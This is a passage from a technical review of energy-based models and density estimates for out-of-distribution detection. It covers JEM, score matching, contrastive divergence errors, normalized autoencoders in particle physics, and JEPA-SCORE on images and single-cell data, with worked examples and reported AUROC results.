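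Without fine-tuning, the energy score performed almost the same as confidence, although Shah describes it as a "meaningful improvement". Both methods did worse than guessing on flowers, as they tended to rank a flower as more familiar than an apple leaf. A threshold that accepted 95% of leaves would also have accepted 99.6% of the flowers. The network's features were more informative than its logits. The distance in feature space to the five nearest training images separated flowers from leaves with an AUROC of 0.81.

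Fine-tuning reduced the share of missed flowers to 21.2%, while classification accuracy, averaged over the classes, fell from 93.4% to 92.3%. Shah set the margins to the median energies of held-out leaves and held-out outliers before fine-tuning, rather than copying them from the 2020 paper, because this model's energies were on a different scale.

The extra class did better still, with near-perfect scores. Shah excludes it from the comparison and treats it as an approximate upper bound because it assumes labeled outliers from the start. But energy fine-tuning used the same 1,600 images, also marked as outliers, so comparing the two is fairer than this suggests. Valdenegro-Toro warns that detectors trained on outliers tend to fail on kinds of unfamiliar input missing from training. The extra class passed one test of this kind, since it was tested on cars, textures and flowers, which were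 not among its training outliers. A harder test would have been apple leaves with a disease the classifier had never seen. The original dataset contained rarer classes that could have served for this, but Shah removed them before training and did not use them as unfamiliar test images.

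## Models trained to assign an energy to every input

Ordinary classifier training doesn't account for how common an input is. The alternative is to train the energy function so that its Gibbs distribution over inputs, $p(x)=e^{-E(x)}/Z$, matches the training data. A high energy would then mean that similar inputs are rare in the data. Researchers have found several ways to train such models without computing $Z$, but not knowing $Z$ makes it hard to check whether the training worked.

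### Maximum likelihood without the partition function

Maximum likelihood training adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to make the training data as probable as possible. For one training example, the loss is

$$-\log p_\theta(x)=E_\theta(x)+\log Z_\theta$$

Lowering every energy by 1 reduces the first term by 1 but increases $\log Z$ by 1, so the loss stays the same. To reduce the loss, a model has to lower the energy of the data relative to that of all other inputs.

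For images, no program can compute $\log Z$, but its gradient is easier to handle:

$$\nabla_\theta\log Z_\theta=\frac{1}{Z_\theta}\int\nabla_\theta e^{-E_\theta(x)}\,dx=-\int p_\theta(x)\,\nabla_\theta E_\theta(x)\,dx$$

The last integral is an average over the model's own distribution, and one can estimate an average from samples. The gradient of the whole loss is therefore

$$\nabla_\theta L=\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\big[\nabla_\theta E_\theta(x)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{model}}\big[\nabla_\theta E_\theta(x)\big]$$

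Each update lowers the energy of training examples and raises the energy of the model's samples.

Suppose only three inputs exist, A, B and C, which make up 70%, 20% and 10% of the data. If the model starts with an energy of 0 for each, it gives each a probability of 1/3. A is more common in the data than in the model's samples, so training lowers its energy at a rate of 0.70 − 0.33 = 0.37. The energies of B and C rise at rates of 0.13 and 0.23. The energies stop changing when the model's probabilities equal those of the data, for example at energies of 0.36, 1.61 and 2.30. Energies of 10.36, 11.61 and 12.30 would fit equally well.

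The samples usually come from Langevin dynamics, a procedure that starts from some input and repeatedly moves it downhill in energy while adding random noise $\epsilon_t$ of variance 1:

$$x_{t+1}=x_t-\frac{\alpha}{2}\nabla_xE_\theta(x_t)+\sqrt{\alpha}\,\epsilon_t$$

This step doesn't need $Z$ either, because $Z$ is the same for every $x$ and its gradient with respect to $x$ is therefore zero. The chain would produce correct samples if its steps kept shrinking and it ran forever. But each step takes about as much computation as one training step of an ordinary classifier, so researchers stop early. Training with these shortened chains is called contrastive divergence. The original version starts each chain at a training example, while the persistent version continues chains saved in a buffer from earlier updates. *Out-of-distribution Detection with Energy-based Models* (Elflein, 2021) points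 out that the resulting samples follow the model's distribution only approximately.

### Matching slopes

Score matching avoids sampling. It fits the slope of the log-density with respect to the input, which is $-\nabla_xE_\theta(x)$ and does not contain $Z$. The slope of the true density is unknown, but integration by parts turns the mismatch into a loss that needs only training data:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\Big[\tfrac12\lVert\nabla_xE_\theta(x)\rVert^2-\sum_i\frac{\partial^2E_\theta(x)}{\partial x_i^2}\Big]$$

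The loss is low if the data lie where the energy has little slope and curves upward, as at the bottom of a valley. For one-dimensional data with mean 0 and variance 4, and an energy of $ux^2/2$, the loss is $2u^2-u$, which is lowest at $u=1/4$. That energy defines a Gaussian with variance 4, so the method recovers the data's variance without computing the normalizer.

For a color image of 32 by 32 pixels, this sum has 3,072 second derivatives, which makes the loss slow to compute. Sliced score matching speeds this up by measuring the curvature along random directions.

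Slopes carry little information about how common one cluster of data is relative to another. Suppose 90% of the data lie in one cluster and 10% in another far away. Adding 5 to all energies in the second cluster changes the slope only in the gap between them, where there are no data, so the loss hardly changes. The learned energies can therefore be badly wrong about which cluster is more common, even if they are accurate within each.

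### Reading a classifier as a density

The joint energy model (JEM) applies this kind of training to a classifier. Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier Is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, take the logits $f_y(x)$ of an ordinary network and read them as a joint density over images and labels:

$$p(x,y)=\frac{e^{f_y(x)}}{Z},\qquad p(x)=\frac{\sum_ye^{f_y(x)}}{Z}=\frac{e^{-E(x)}}{Z}$$

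$E(x)$ is the same free energy that the energy score uses. Dividing $p(x,y)$ by $p(x)$ cancels $Z$ and gives the usual softmax probabilities. The training objective splits into two terms, $\log p(x,y)=\log p(y\mid x)+\log p(x)$. Training uses cross-entropy for the first term and persistent contrastive divergence for the second. Adding a constant to all of an image's logits doesn't change the first term but does change $p(x)$, so the second term can constrain this offset, which cross-entropy cannot.

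JEM reached 92.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 95.8% for a standard network of similar design. On CIFAR-100, its confidence almost matched its accuracy, while the same network trained only as a classifier was highly overconfident. This calibration applies to the labels of familiar images and does not show that $p(x)$ is correct. JEM's $p(x)$ was poor at distinguishing CIFAR-10 images from house numbers.

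The density also varied with the subject of the image. Among images that JEM generated, the 100 with the highest density all showed automobiles. Within a class, JEM assigned the highest densities to centered objects on white backgrounds. Many density models similarly assign higher densities to simple images. A detector based on this density would flag some kinds of in-distribution images more often than others.

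Grathwohl and colleagues report that their models regularly diverged during training and that they had to restart them, often from a saved checkpoint with a different random seed. Occasionally a chain from the buffer had a far higher energy than the rest, and its gradient dominated the update. Training was more stable with 80-step chains from fresh starts, but these took too much compute, so they used 20 steps and the buffer. They also noticed that the images were almost always frogs in recently started chains and cars in old ones, which means that not all the chains had reached the model's distribution.

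### Later versions of JEM

In *Towards Reliable Deep Foundation Models*, Xixi Liu (2025) replaced the Langevin chains with sliced score matching. The models converged without restarts, and the expected calibration error on CIFAR-10 fell from 4.20% to 2.62%, while accuracy fell from 92.8% to 90.7%. Out-of-distribution detection also improved, but not reliably. Liu trained a small network 50 times on each of two other datasets, one of toys and one of rotated digits, and tested how well it detected images of house numbers as unfamiliar. Adding score matching raised the average AUROC from 0.57 to 0.86 for networks trained on toys but lowered it from 0.82 to 0.61 for those trained on rotated digits.

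*Towards Bridging the Performance Gaps of Joint Energy-based Models* (Yang, Su and Ji, 2022) introduced SADA-JEM, which keeps the chains. It searches for parameters whose neighbors also have a low loss, and it no longer trains the density on cropped and padded images. With 20 steps it reached 96.1% accuracy, compared with 96.2% for a plain classifier, and it remained stable with as few as five steps. With ten steps its calibration error was 2.04%.

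The table shows AUROC values for models trained on CIFAR-10. CelebA contains photographs of faces.

| Model and score | House numbers | CIFAR-100 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain classifier, confidence | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| JEM, confidence | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| JEM, density | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| JEM with score matching, density | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| SADA-JEM (20 steps), density | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.95 |

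Yang and colleagues attribute much of JEM's weakness to the cropped and padded images, which spread the learned density over pictures unlike the originals. They note that VERA, which uses a generator network instead of sampling chains, also leaves out such images and detects unfamiliar inputs better than JEM. However, VERA scored only 0.33 on CelebA in their comparison, so these images can't be the whole explanation.

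SADA-JEM has not made the approach practical for large images. Going from 32 by 32 to 224 by 224 pixels requires longer chains, and Yang and colleagues say that the computation required still rules out ImageNet. *Comparing SGLD and a fixed-noise predictor-corrector adaptation in canonical joint energy-based models* (2026) still cites the instability of JEM training as a reason to look for other samplers. *Joint Classification and Generation on Tabular Data* (2026) reports that researchers have developed and tested JEMs almost exclusively on images, so there is little evidence for other kinds of data.

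### Where the missing constant matters

Ranking inputs with one model does not require $Z$, because $\log Z$ cancels in the difference between two inputs' log-densities. A threshold on the energy therefore flags the same inputs as a threshold on the density.

The constant returns when one compares two models, A and B, on the same input:

$$\log p_A(x)-\log p_B(x)=E_B(x)-E_A(x)+\log Z_B-\log Z_A$$

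Comparing how well two models fit an input requires the difference between their log normalizing constants as well as the two energies. Suppose an input has an energy of 3 under model A and 5 under model B, with $\log Z_A = 10$ and $\log Z_B = 6$. The negative log-densities are then 13 and 11, so model B fits the input better despite its higher energy. A detector that compares a model of normal data with a model of faults needs this difference of constants, as does an engineer who wants to keep the old energy threshold after retraining a model.

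Grathwohl and colleagues had the same problem within a single network when they trained one version of JEM on the density of images given each class, $p(x\mid y)$. Each class then has its own unknown constant, so the class with the lowest energy may not be the most probable. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 92.9% to 30.1%.

Even with a normalized density, computing the probability that an input is unfamiliar requires, by Bayes' rule, a density for unfamiliar inputs and an estimate of how often they occur. If 1% of inputs are unfamiliar, and the density at a given input is 50 times as high for unfamiliar inputs as for familiar ones, the probability that this input is unfamiliar is $0.5/(0.5+0.99)$, or 34%.

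A model can have an exact partition function without estimating the density of its inputs. *Probabilistic Energy-Based Neural Networks for Uncertainty-Aware Collider Data Analyses* (Ramos, Hammad and colleagues, 2026) builds a classifier for particle collisions with two labels. Each label has a learned point in latent space, and the energy is the squared distance from the event's latent to that point. The partition function is a sum of two terms, so the label probabilities are exact. The classifier flags unusual events by their distance to the nearer point. But moving a latent away from the line through the two points, at right angles to it, raises both energies equally, which leaves the label probabilities and the training loss unchanged. The loss therefore does not require familiar events to stay close to either point.

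The threshold in that classifier is the 99th percentile of energies on held-out familiar events, which fixes the false alarm rate at about 1%. The share of noisy events below the threshold depends on the noise, so this rate can't also be an estimate of how much noise gets through, as Ramos and colleagues describe it.

### Comparing training methods

*On Out-of-distribution Detection with Energy-based Models* (Elflein, Charpentier and colleagues, 2021) tests whether energy-based training itself improves detection. It compares contrastive divergence, sliced score matching and VERA on two tabular datasets and two image datasets, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. The baselines are a normalizing flow, which turns random noise into data by invertible steps and so has a density that can be computed exactly, and the energy score of an ordinary classifier.

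They measured average precision, for which 100 is perfect. With equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar inputs, guessing gives 50 and a completely reversed ranking gives 31. On average, contrastive divergence scored 11.9% higher than the flow and VERA 4.3% higher, while sliced score matching scored 4.3% lower. Results for the same method also varied widely. Contrastive divergence scored 61 at distinguishing CIFAR-10 from house numbers, with a standard deviation of 25.

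All three methods beat the classifier's energy score, by 36% to 63%. Part of this gap comes from the energy score's poor results on the two tabular datasets, where the unfamiliar inputs were classes held out of training, such as patches of sky. The energy score reached only 33 on both datasets, while the flow reached 99 and 94. The energy score ranked the held-out classes as more familiar than almost all of the known ones.

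Adding a JEM-style label loss improved the detection of natural unfamiliar inputs (real pictures or measurements) by 29.61% on average. The large improvements came mostly from clothing pictures and one of the tabular datasets. On CIFAR-10, labels changed the three methods' scores by −11%, +7% and −1%. Elflein and colleagues conclude that labels lead the network to learn features that reflect content, while energy training alone gives high density to any structured image.

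Labels helped more when Elflein and colleagues first trained a classifier and then trained the energy on its features instead of on pixels. This improved detection of natural inputs by 53.65% on average, and by about 50% for every method on CIFAR-10.

Their architectural fix needs no labels. After each block, they inserted a layer that reduced the number of channels to a fifth, so the network had to discard redundant detail. On CIFAR-10, this bottleneck improved detection of natural inputs by 15% to 20% and of artificial inputs, such as noise and single-color images, by 20% to 33%. It also helped in almost every other case, with one small decline on the clothing pictures.

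### Energies that define no distribution

The label loss lowered the detection of artificial inputs by 11.74% on average, and the decline grew with the weight on that loss. Elflein and colleagues found that with a high weight, the unnormalized density $e^{-E(x)}$ grew exponentially with distance from the data, which likely explains the decline. This growth probably has the cause described earlier for ReLU classifiers, whose logits change linearly far from the data and can push the energy down without limit.

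If the density keeps growing in this way, $Z$ is infinite and the energy does not correspond to any probability distribution. For example, with the one-dimensional energy $-|x|/2$, the integral of $e^{|x|/2}$ is about 590 from −10 to 10, 88,000 from −20 to 20, and 1.9 billion from −40 to 40. Such an energy can still be used to rank inputs, but it ranks the most extreme ones as the most familiar.

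Pixel values have a limited range, which keeps $Z$ finite for images. The energy can still fail on inputs outside that range, such as when a software bug skips the step that scales pixels to between 0 and 1. Elflein and colleagues tested this with unscaled images. On CIFAR-10, the flow detected them perfectly, scoring 100. The plain classifier's energy scored 31, a completely reversed ranking, and contrastive divergence averaged 58 with a standard deviation of 38.

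Adding a term such as $\lVert x\rVert^2/(2s^2)$ to the energy of a ReLU network makes $Z$ finite, because the network's output changes at most linearly at large distances and the quadratic term eventually outweighs any fall. The distance from the origin at which this happens grows with $s$, so a large $s$ leaves a wide region between the data and that distance where the energy can still be low.

### Correct samples, wrong densities

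Training can also cause errors closer to the data that are hard to notice. Kim and Ye (2022), in *Mitigating Out-of-Distribution Data Density Overestimation in Energy-Based Models*, used chains of 40 steps to train an energy on one-dimensional data from two narrow, equally common clusters, centered at −0.5 and 0.5. Both valleys in the learned energy were too wide, and one was much deeper than the other. The model assigned a higher density to a large part of the empty space than to half of the region that contained data. Training still appeared to have succeeded, because the updates shrank to almost nothing and the chains' samples matched the data.

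Two shortcuts caused this. The first is the use of short chains, which usually end in the valley where they start. The share of samples in each cluster therefore depends on how many chains start nearby, not on the valley's depth. Training stops once those shares match the data, regardless of the valleys' depths.

The second shortcut is a step size too large for the noise. If the step size is $\rho$ times the noise variance, a chain that runs to convergence samples from $e^{-\rho E(x)}$ instead of $e^{-E(x)}$. Kim and Ye prove that training can then settle on a density proportional to $p(x)^{1/\rho}$, where $p$ is the data density. With the $\rho=10$ they used, a region 1,000 times as dense as another in the data would be only twice as dense in the model, so unfamiliar inputs would get far too much density relative to familiar ones.

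JEM's settings were much more extreme. Its step size of 2 requires noise with a standard deviation of 1.41, but Grathwohl and colleagues used 0.01, so $\rho$ was 20,000. Yang and colleagues list a noise of zero for SADA-JEM, so its chains only move downhill in energy. Chains this short don't converge, so the formula doesn't give the exact error. Still, SADA-JEM's high AUROC values are evidence that it ranks inputs well on those test sets, not that its density is correct.

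A buffer of old chains did not help in Kim and Ye's experiment, because a chain that continued from one cluster stayed there. Computing the average over the model's distribution on a grid of points solved the problem, but a grid works only in low dimensions. Random starting points cover very little of a high-dimensional space. If each of the 3,072 values in a small color image is drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, the length of the image vector is almost always between 31 and 33, whereas an all-gray image has length 0 and an all-white image has length 55. Training never corrects the energies of such images unless the chains happen to reach them.

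Kim and Ye's method replaces the chains with points optimized to spread evenly over the region where the model has density. On Fashion-MNIST, a model trained this way detected unfamiliar images significantly better than one trained with short chains.

### Checking log-densities against the truth

Most tests of these models measure only ranking, because nobody knows the true density of photographs. *NAE, Statistically* (Das, Ostertag-Henning and colleagues, 2026), a particle physics study of normalized autoencoders, is a rare exception. An autoencoder compresses an input and then reconstructs it, and physicists often use the squared reconstruction error to look for anomalies. An ordinary autoencoder is trained only to make this error small on its training data. A normalized autoencoder is trained by maximum likelihood with this error as its energy, so training also raises the error on the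 model's own samples.

The first test used two-dimensional points from two well-separated Gaussian clusters, for which the true density is known. Das and colleagues computed $Z$ by summing over a grid of 500 by 500 points. The learned and true log-densities had a correlation of 0.979 across the grid. For most test points, the learned log-density was within 10% of the true one. At a log-density of −5, a 10% error changes the density by a factor of about 1.6. A classifier trained to tell the model's samples from real ones did little better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.536.

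A Bayesian version, in which the weights of the last layer are random, also estimates an uncertainty for each log-density. These uncertainties were slightly too small on the test data and generally less accurate away from the clusters. Where the true log-density was below −40, the learned value no longer matched it. The uncertainties were thus least reliable for the inputs on which a correct alarm matters most. Results in these outer regions also varied between training runs.

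The second test used simulated images of jets, the sprays of particles that collisions produce. Some came from top quarks and the rest were ordinary jets, which have a simpler structure. An ordinary autoencoder trained on top-quark jets reconstructed the simpler jets well and so failed to flag them, with an AUROC of 0.39. Normalized training raised this to 0.81. When top-quark jets were the anomaly instead, the AUROC rose only from 0.895 to 0.904, but the false alarm rate at the threshold that caught 20% of them increased from 0.94% to 1.34%.

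A grid is impossible with 1,600 pixels per image, so the physicists checked the densities indirectly. They trained one model on each kind of jet and compared the difference in energies with the log of the density ratio, which they estimated with a well-calibrated classifier. The correlation was 0.851 for the normalized autoencoders and 0.878 for the Bayesian ones. They also had to add constants of −1.91 and −3.03 to the fit to account for the unknown difference between the two models' values of $\log Z$. Without these constants, the density ratios would be wrong by factors of about 7 and 21.

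These correlations show that the energies contain information about the densities, but the jet models did not fully learn the densities. A classifier could easily tell the images they generated from real ones, which would be impossible if the distributions matched. The jet training also used less noise than its step size required, a shortcut that Kim and Ye criticize, whereas the two-dimensional test used the correct ratio of noise to step size.

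The scale of the energies was also a problem. In two dimensions, the models learned a suitable temperature during training. For jets, they often failed to, and Das and colleagues set it by hand so that a difference of 1 in energy corresponded to a difference of 1 in the log-ratio. This requires examples of both kinds of jet. Physicists searching for unknown particles would have to simulate what they hope to find, and Das and colleagues ask for ideas on how to learn the temperature without such a simulation.

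## Density estimates from joint-embedding models

Balestriero, Ballas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gaussian Embeddings* that the term that prevents collapse in JEPA training also forces the encoder to learn the density of its training data, even though density estimation isn't an explicit goal of the training. If they are right, anyone with a trained JEPA encoder can estimate how common an input is without training another model. They call this estimate JEPA-SCORE.

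### From slope to density

The idea is easiest to see in one dimension. Suppose the data are single numbers, and an increasing encoder $f$ spreads them evenly between 0 and 1. A short interval of length $dx$ contains a share $p(x)\,dx$ of the data. The encoder maps it to an interval of length $f'(x)\,dx$, and because the outputs cover the range evenly, this length is also the share of the data inside. The slope therefore equals the density, and

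$$\log p(x)=\log f'(x)$$

For example, suppose 80% of the data lie evenly between 0 and 1 and the other 20% lie evenly between 1 and 3. The densities are 0.8 and 0.1. To spread its outputs evenly between 0 and 1, the encoder has to map the first interval to the range from 0 to 0.8 and the second to the range from 0.8 to 1, so its slopes are also 0.8 and 0.1. The even spread of the outputs fixes the normalization, so no partition function is needed.

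Real encoders have many inputs and outputs, so the slope becomes a matrix. This matrix, the Jacobian $J_f(x)$, contains the slope of every output with respect to every input. Its singular values $\sigma_k$ are the factors by which the encoder stretches small changes to the input along perpendicular directions. Stretching by 3 in one direction and by 0.5 in another multiplies areas by 1.5. For an invertible encoder whose latents have density $p_Z$,

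$$\log p(x)=\log p_Z(f(x))+\sum_k\log\sigma_k(J_f(x))$$

JEPA-SCORE is the sum on the right, without the $p_Z$ term. A high score means that similar inputs are common, so its negative serves as an energy.

### Dropping the Gaussian term

The theory assumes that the latents follow a standard Gaussian, for which $\log p_Z(z)$ is a constant minus $\lVert z\rVert^2/2$. In $K$ dimensions, the squared length $\lVert z\rVert^2$ averages $K$ and has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2K}$. For $K=256$, about 95% of latents have a length between 14.5 and 17.3. The latents lie close to a sphere and cover it evenly, much as the outputs in the one-dimensional example cover the range from 0 to 1. Balestriero and colleagues therefore treat $p_Z$ as constant.

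The dropped term is constant only in relative terms. Its standard deviation is $\sqrt{K/2}$, which grows with the dimension $K$ and is 11.3 for $K=256$. Dropping it does little harm if the scores vary much more than this. For example, *LeCellModel* (Karin, Bakulin and Yosef, 2026) trained a JEPA with 256 outputs on gene activity in heart cells, and the model's scores had a standard deviation of 88.

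The argument is weaker for unfamiliar inputs, because training does not control the length of their latents. A latent twice the usual length would have a squared length of 1,024 instead of 256, and the dropped term would have lowered its log-density by 384 relative to a latent of the usual length. JEPA-SCORE omits this difference, but a detector could check the latent's length separately with almost no extra computation.

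### Conditions on the theorem

Balestriero and colleagues assume in their proof that the JEPA's training has reached its optimum and that its latents are actually Gaussian. If the latents' density in some region is ten times what a Gaussian would give, the score there is too low by $\log 10$, or about 2.3.

Common penalties against collapse don't guarantee Gaussian latents. VICReg controls only variances and covariances. If every coordinate of the latent is independently +1 or −1 with equal chance, all the variances are 1 and all the covariances are 0, but the latents sit on the corners of a cube. Arnez and Gomez-Villa (2026), in *The SIGReg Objective as Variational Free Energy*, explain that VICReg in effect raises an upper bound on the entropy of the latents, a measure of how spread out they are. The bound can rise while the entropy stays the same. SIGReg compares the latents with a full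 Gaussian distribution along random directions, but in high dimensions it could also fail to detect the cube, because a weighted sum of many independent ±1 values is close to Gaussian.

A further condition concerns inputs that share a latent. Suppose the encoder sends two inputs, A and B, to the same point, and their densities are 0.6 and 0.2. For the outputs to be evenly spread, the slopes need only satisfy

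$$\frac{0.6}{s_A}+\frac{0.2}{s_B}=1$$

Slopes of 0.8 for both A and B would satisfy the theory's condition, and the score would then imply that they are equally common. Slopes of 0.75 for A and 1 for B would also satisfy it, but the score would then imply that B is more common, although A is three times as common. The theory determines the density only up to this kind of rescaling among inputs with the same latent.

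JEPA training creates such groups by design, because it pulls together the latents of different crops or masked versions of one image. The theorem therefore estimates the density of the original images from an average over the altered versions. JEPA-SCORE uses a single version instead of the average. Other groups arise because the encoder has fewer outputs than inputs, so small changes to the input in some directions barely affect the outputs, as with a classifier's last layer. One of Karin and colleagues' models reduces 3,000 gene measurements to 256 outputs, which leaves at least 2,744 such directions around any cell.

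### Evidence from mixtures and photographs

Balestriero and colleagues checked the theory against known densities by training encoders on 512 to 4,096 samples from Gaussian mixtures in 64 to 512 dimensions. The correlation between JEPA-SCORE and the true log-density ranged from 0.64 to 0.94. It usually rose with more samples, but in 256 dimensions it fell from 0.83 with 1,024 samples to 0.69 with 2,048.

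Correlation does not measure scale. If every difference in score were half the true difference in log-density, the correlation would still be perfect, but a region 100 times as dense as another would appear only 10 times as dense. The researchers also used the slope of the score to draw samples in a two-dimensional example, and the samples looked like the original data. This is better evidence that the scale is right, but only in two dimensions.

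They then computed the score for large pretrained encoders: DINOv2, two versions of I-JEPA, and MetaCLIP, which was trained on images paired with text. They plotted histograms of the scores for 5,000 images from each of five datasets. Photographs of galaxies, which they describe as absent from training, scored much lower than ImageNet photographs. Handwritten digits and galaxies stood out less with the I-JEPA trained on the smaller ImageNet collection than with the encoders trained on more data. Within single ImageNet classes, the different encoders largely agreed on the most and least typical images. In bird classes, flying birds scored high and perched birds low.

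The paper reports no AUROC or FPR95 and no results on a standard OOD benchmark. Distinguishing galaxies from everyday photographs is also an easy test. None of these encoders was trained with an explicit test for Gaussian latents, so the theorem's central assumption may hold only approximately for them.

### A test on rare cells

Karin and colleagues report AUROC values for a different task. They used a public dataset of human blood cells, some of which had been exposed to a signaling protein (IL-10 or IL-4). They mixed a small share of these stimulated cells into resting cells of the same type, trained a JEPA with SIGReg on the mixture without labels, and checked whether the stimulated cells got low scores. The table compares JEPA-SCORE with the best of seven other detectors in each case.

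| Protein and cell type | JEPA-SCORE, 1% stimulated | Best other, 1% | JEPA-SCORE, 10% stimulated | Best other, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IL-10, CD16 monocytes | 0.835 | 0.863 | 0.832 | 0.751 |
| IL-10, CD14 monocytes | 0.749 | 0.737 | 0.744 | 0.642 |
| IL-4, CD14 monocytes | 0.906 | 0.912 | 0.845 | 0.798 |
| IL-4, CD16 monocytes (weak response) | 0.667 | 0.775 | 0.690 | 0.667 |

JEPA-SCORE was best in only one of the four cases when 1% of the cells were stimulated, but it was best in all four at 10%, because the other detectors got worse as stimulated cells became more common. Many of those detectors measure distances between cells, and stimulated cells have more close neighbors when there are more of them.

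The stimulated cells were part of the training data, so this is not strictly a test of OOD detection. A safety monitor has to recognize inputs the model was not trained on. Karin and colleagues call it an open question how the score behaves for cells outside the range of the training data.

The score also doesn't work quite as the theorem describes. In the JEPA's latent space, stimulated cells appeared more tightly packed than resting ones. For IL-10 and CD16 monocytes at 1%, a nearest-neighbor detector had an AUROC of 0.27, compared with 0.84 for JEPA-SCORE. Exactly Gaussian latents would have no such overcrowded region. Karin and colleagues explain that SIGReg averages over a whole batch, so a rare group has little influence on it and its latents can stay bunched together. By the formula for $\log p(x)$, a latent density that is too high makes the score too low. JEPA-SCORE therefore probably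 exaggerates how rare these cells are, which helps detection but makes the score a worse estimate of density.

Other results support the link to Gaussian latents. Karin and colleagues computed the same Jacobian score for scVI, an autoencoder for cell data, when 5% of the cells were stimulated. scVI's AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.61, compared with 0.71 to 0.87 for the JEPA. Replacing SIGReg with VICReg lowered the AUROC for IL-10 by 0.03 on average. In a study of diseased lungs, 69% of one rare group of immune cells were among the lowest-scoring 1% with SIGReg, compared with 37% with VICReg.

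### How users read the score

Karin and colleagues treat JEPA-SCORE as a relative score, not a calibrated log-density. Their data and training depart from the theorem's assumptions in several ways. For example, the counts are sparse, and one training term removes differences between laboratories. They compare scores only between cells of the same type. In the heart data, cell types with more cells tended to have higher average scores, with a rank correlation of 0.86. A density estimate should behave this way, but the number of cells of each type depends partly on how the laboratories collected them. An alarm with one threshold for all cells would mostly flag the less abundant types.

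Rankings were fairly stable when the researchers retrained the model with different random seeds. About 90% of the cells that scored in the lowest 1% in one run were also in the lowest 1% in another. Changing how many genes were hidden during training reduced this overlap to 81% in one of two datasets. The researchers say they cannot yet separate genuine rarity from the model's own uncertainty.

The scale of the score is less stable than the ranking. After Karin and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring fifth of each cell type from the heart data and retrained, the average score rose from −818 to −747. The scale also differs between encoders. For one set of generated images, *Beyond Generative Priors* (Park and Um, 2026) reports average scores of −290 with a small DINOv2, −1,650 with a large one and −723 with MetaCLIP. A threshold is therefore valid only for the encoder it was set on.

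Park and Um use the score to steer an image generator toward unusual pictures. Thirty-one people compared these pictures with those from rival methods and judged Park and Um's more atypical in 77% to 81% of cases, depending on the rival method. People rated the pictures nearly equal to the unguided generator's in quality and match to the prompt. This suggests that the score tracks something people recognize as unusual.

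A pretrained encoder at best estimates the density of its own training data, which may differ greatly from the data a particular system was built for. Of the 25 CIFAR-10 images with the lowest DINOv2 scores, 60% were birds and 24% were airplanes, many of them ostriches and stealth aircraft. Park and Um attribute this to the scarcity of such pictures in DINOv2's web training data. For a system built to handle CIFAR-10 images, all 25 would be in-distribution.

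### The cost of the Jacobian

JEPA-SCORE takes only a few lines of code but a lot of computation. It typically requires one backward pass through the network for each output, followed by a singular value decomposition of the resulting Jacobian matrix. Karin and colleagues limited the computation by using small networks, with two layers each for the encoder and the projector that follows it. They estimate that the Jacobian would take about 2,000 times as much computation per cell for a transformer with over 100 million parameters.

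Park and Um found the exact score too slow to use inside an image generator, so they approximated it with about ten of the largest singular values. With this guidance, Stable Diffusion 1.5 still took 10.44 seconds to generate an image, compared with 1.45 seconds without it. Their settings imply about 13 guided steps per image, so guidance added roughly 0.7 seconds to each. An alarm would not need the gradient that takes up part of that time, but it would have only 0.03 seconds per frame with a camera running at 30 frames per second.

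The approximation may also discard useful information. Park and Um justify it by showing that the top nine singular values account for 78.7% of the variance in singular values across images. But the score adds up the logarithms of the singular values, so a 10% change in one shifts the score by the same amount whether its value is 20 or 0.2. The many small values can therefore matter more than their variance suggests. Keeping the top ten was enough to guide a generator, but this is weaker evidence that the approximation preserves the ranking a detector needs.

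### Predicting a distribution over latents

Some newer JEPAs predict a probability distribution over latents. Their likelihoods don't measure how common an input is. They measure how well a latent fits what the model expected, given the rest of the data. In *VJEPA*, the predictor receives the latent $z_C$ of the visible context and a description $\xi$ of the target, such as its position or time. It outputs a distribution $p(z\mid z_C,\xi)$ over the target's latent $z$, for instance a Gaussian with a learned mean and variance. The training loss is

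$$L=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q}\big[-\log p(z\mid z_C,\xi)\big]+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid x_T)\,\Vert\,\mathcal{N}(0,I)\big)$$

Here $q$ is the distribution that a second encoder gives for the actual target $x_T$. The second term, weighted by $\beta$, measures how far $q$ is from a standard Gaussian.

The learned variance changes how much an error counts. Suppose a latent has one dimension and the prediction misses by 2. Up to a shared constant, the negative log-likelihood is 2.0 if the predicted standard deviation was 1, and 1.2 if it was 2. An ordinary JEPA, with its fixed variance, would give both cases the same score.

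The predictive distribution is normalized over target latents separately for each context, so it does not assign a probability to the context or to the pixels. A strange scene that hardly changes from one moment to the next can therefore get a high likelihood. The predicted variance is not a reliable warning of unfamiliar inputs either, because it reflects how much outcomes varied in the training data, and the loss does not determine what it should be for contexts unlike any in training. *VJEPA* presents its samples as a less compute-intensive alternative to an ensemble of separately trained models. Disagreement between the models in an ensemble can reveal epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data, but samples from a single trained predictor do not provide that comparison.

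The same paper proposes Bayesian JEPA, which multiplies the predicted distribution by a second one that represents a goal or a constraint, then normalizes the product. If both distributions are Gaussian, the result is a Gaussian whose mean is the average of their means, weighted by precision (the inverse of the variance). For example, if the predicted distribution has mean 0 and the goal distribution has mean 4, both with variance 1, the result has mean 2 and variance 0.5. Two distributions that both had mean 2 and variance 1 would give the same result.

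A conflict between the goal and the prediction therefore shows up in the normalizing constant, not in the combined variance. The constant is about 55 times smaller when the centers are 0 and 4 than when they coincide, and a planner that keeps only the normalized result discards this information. A safety monitor should also check the predicted distribution before the goal is included, because the product describes where the system would be if it also met the goal.

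The conference version of *VJEPA* covers image benchmarks, a simulated running cheetah, and simulated systems with a distracting source of noise. Its main finding is that models that predict latents cope better with such noise than models that reconstruct observations. Ignoring noise is useful for planning, but a model can do this well and still predict variances that are ten times too small. Only a calibration test, like the one described earlier for a stochastic image JEPA, would reveal this error.

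### Probabilistic joint embeddings

In *Joint Embedding Variational Bayes*, Oji and Fieguth (2026) report results on an OOD benchmark. Their model, VJE, compares two altered views of the same image. A network infers a Gaussian over possible latents from the latent of one view, and a likelihood measures how well a sample from that Gaussian matches the latent of the other view. The likelihood has one factor for direction and one for length. Both use Student's t-distribution, whose heavy tails limit the influence of large errors.

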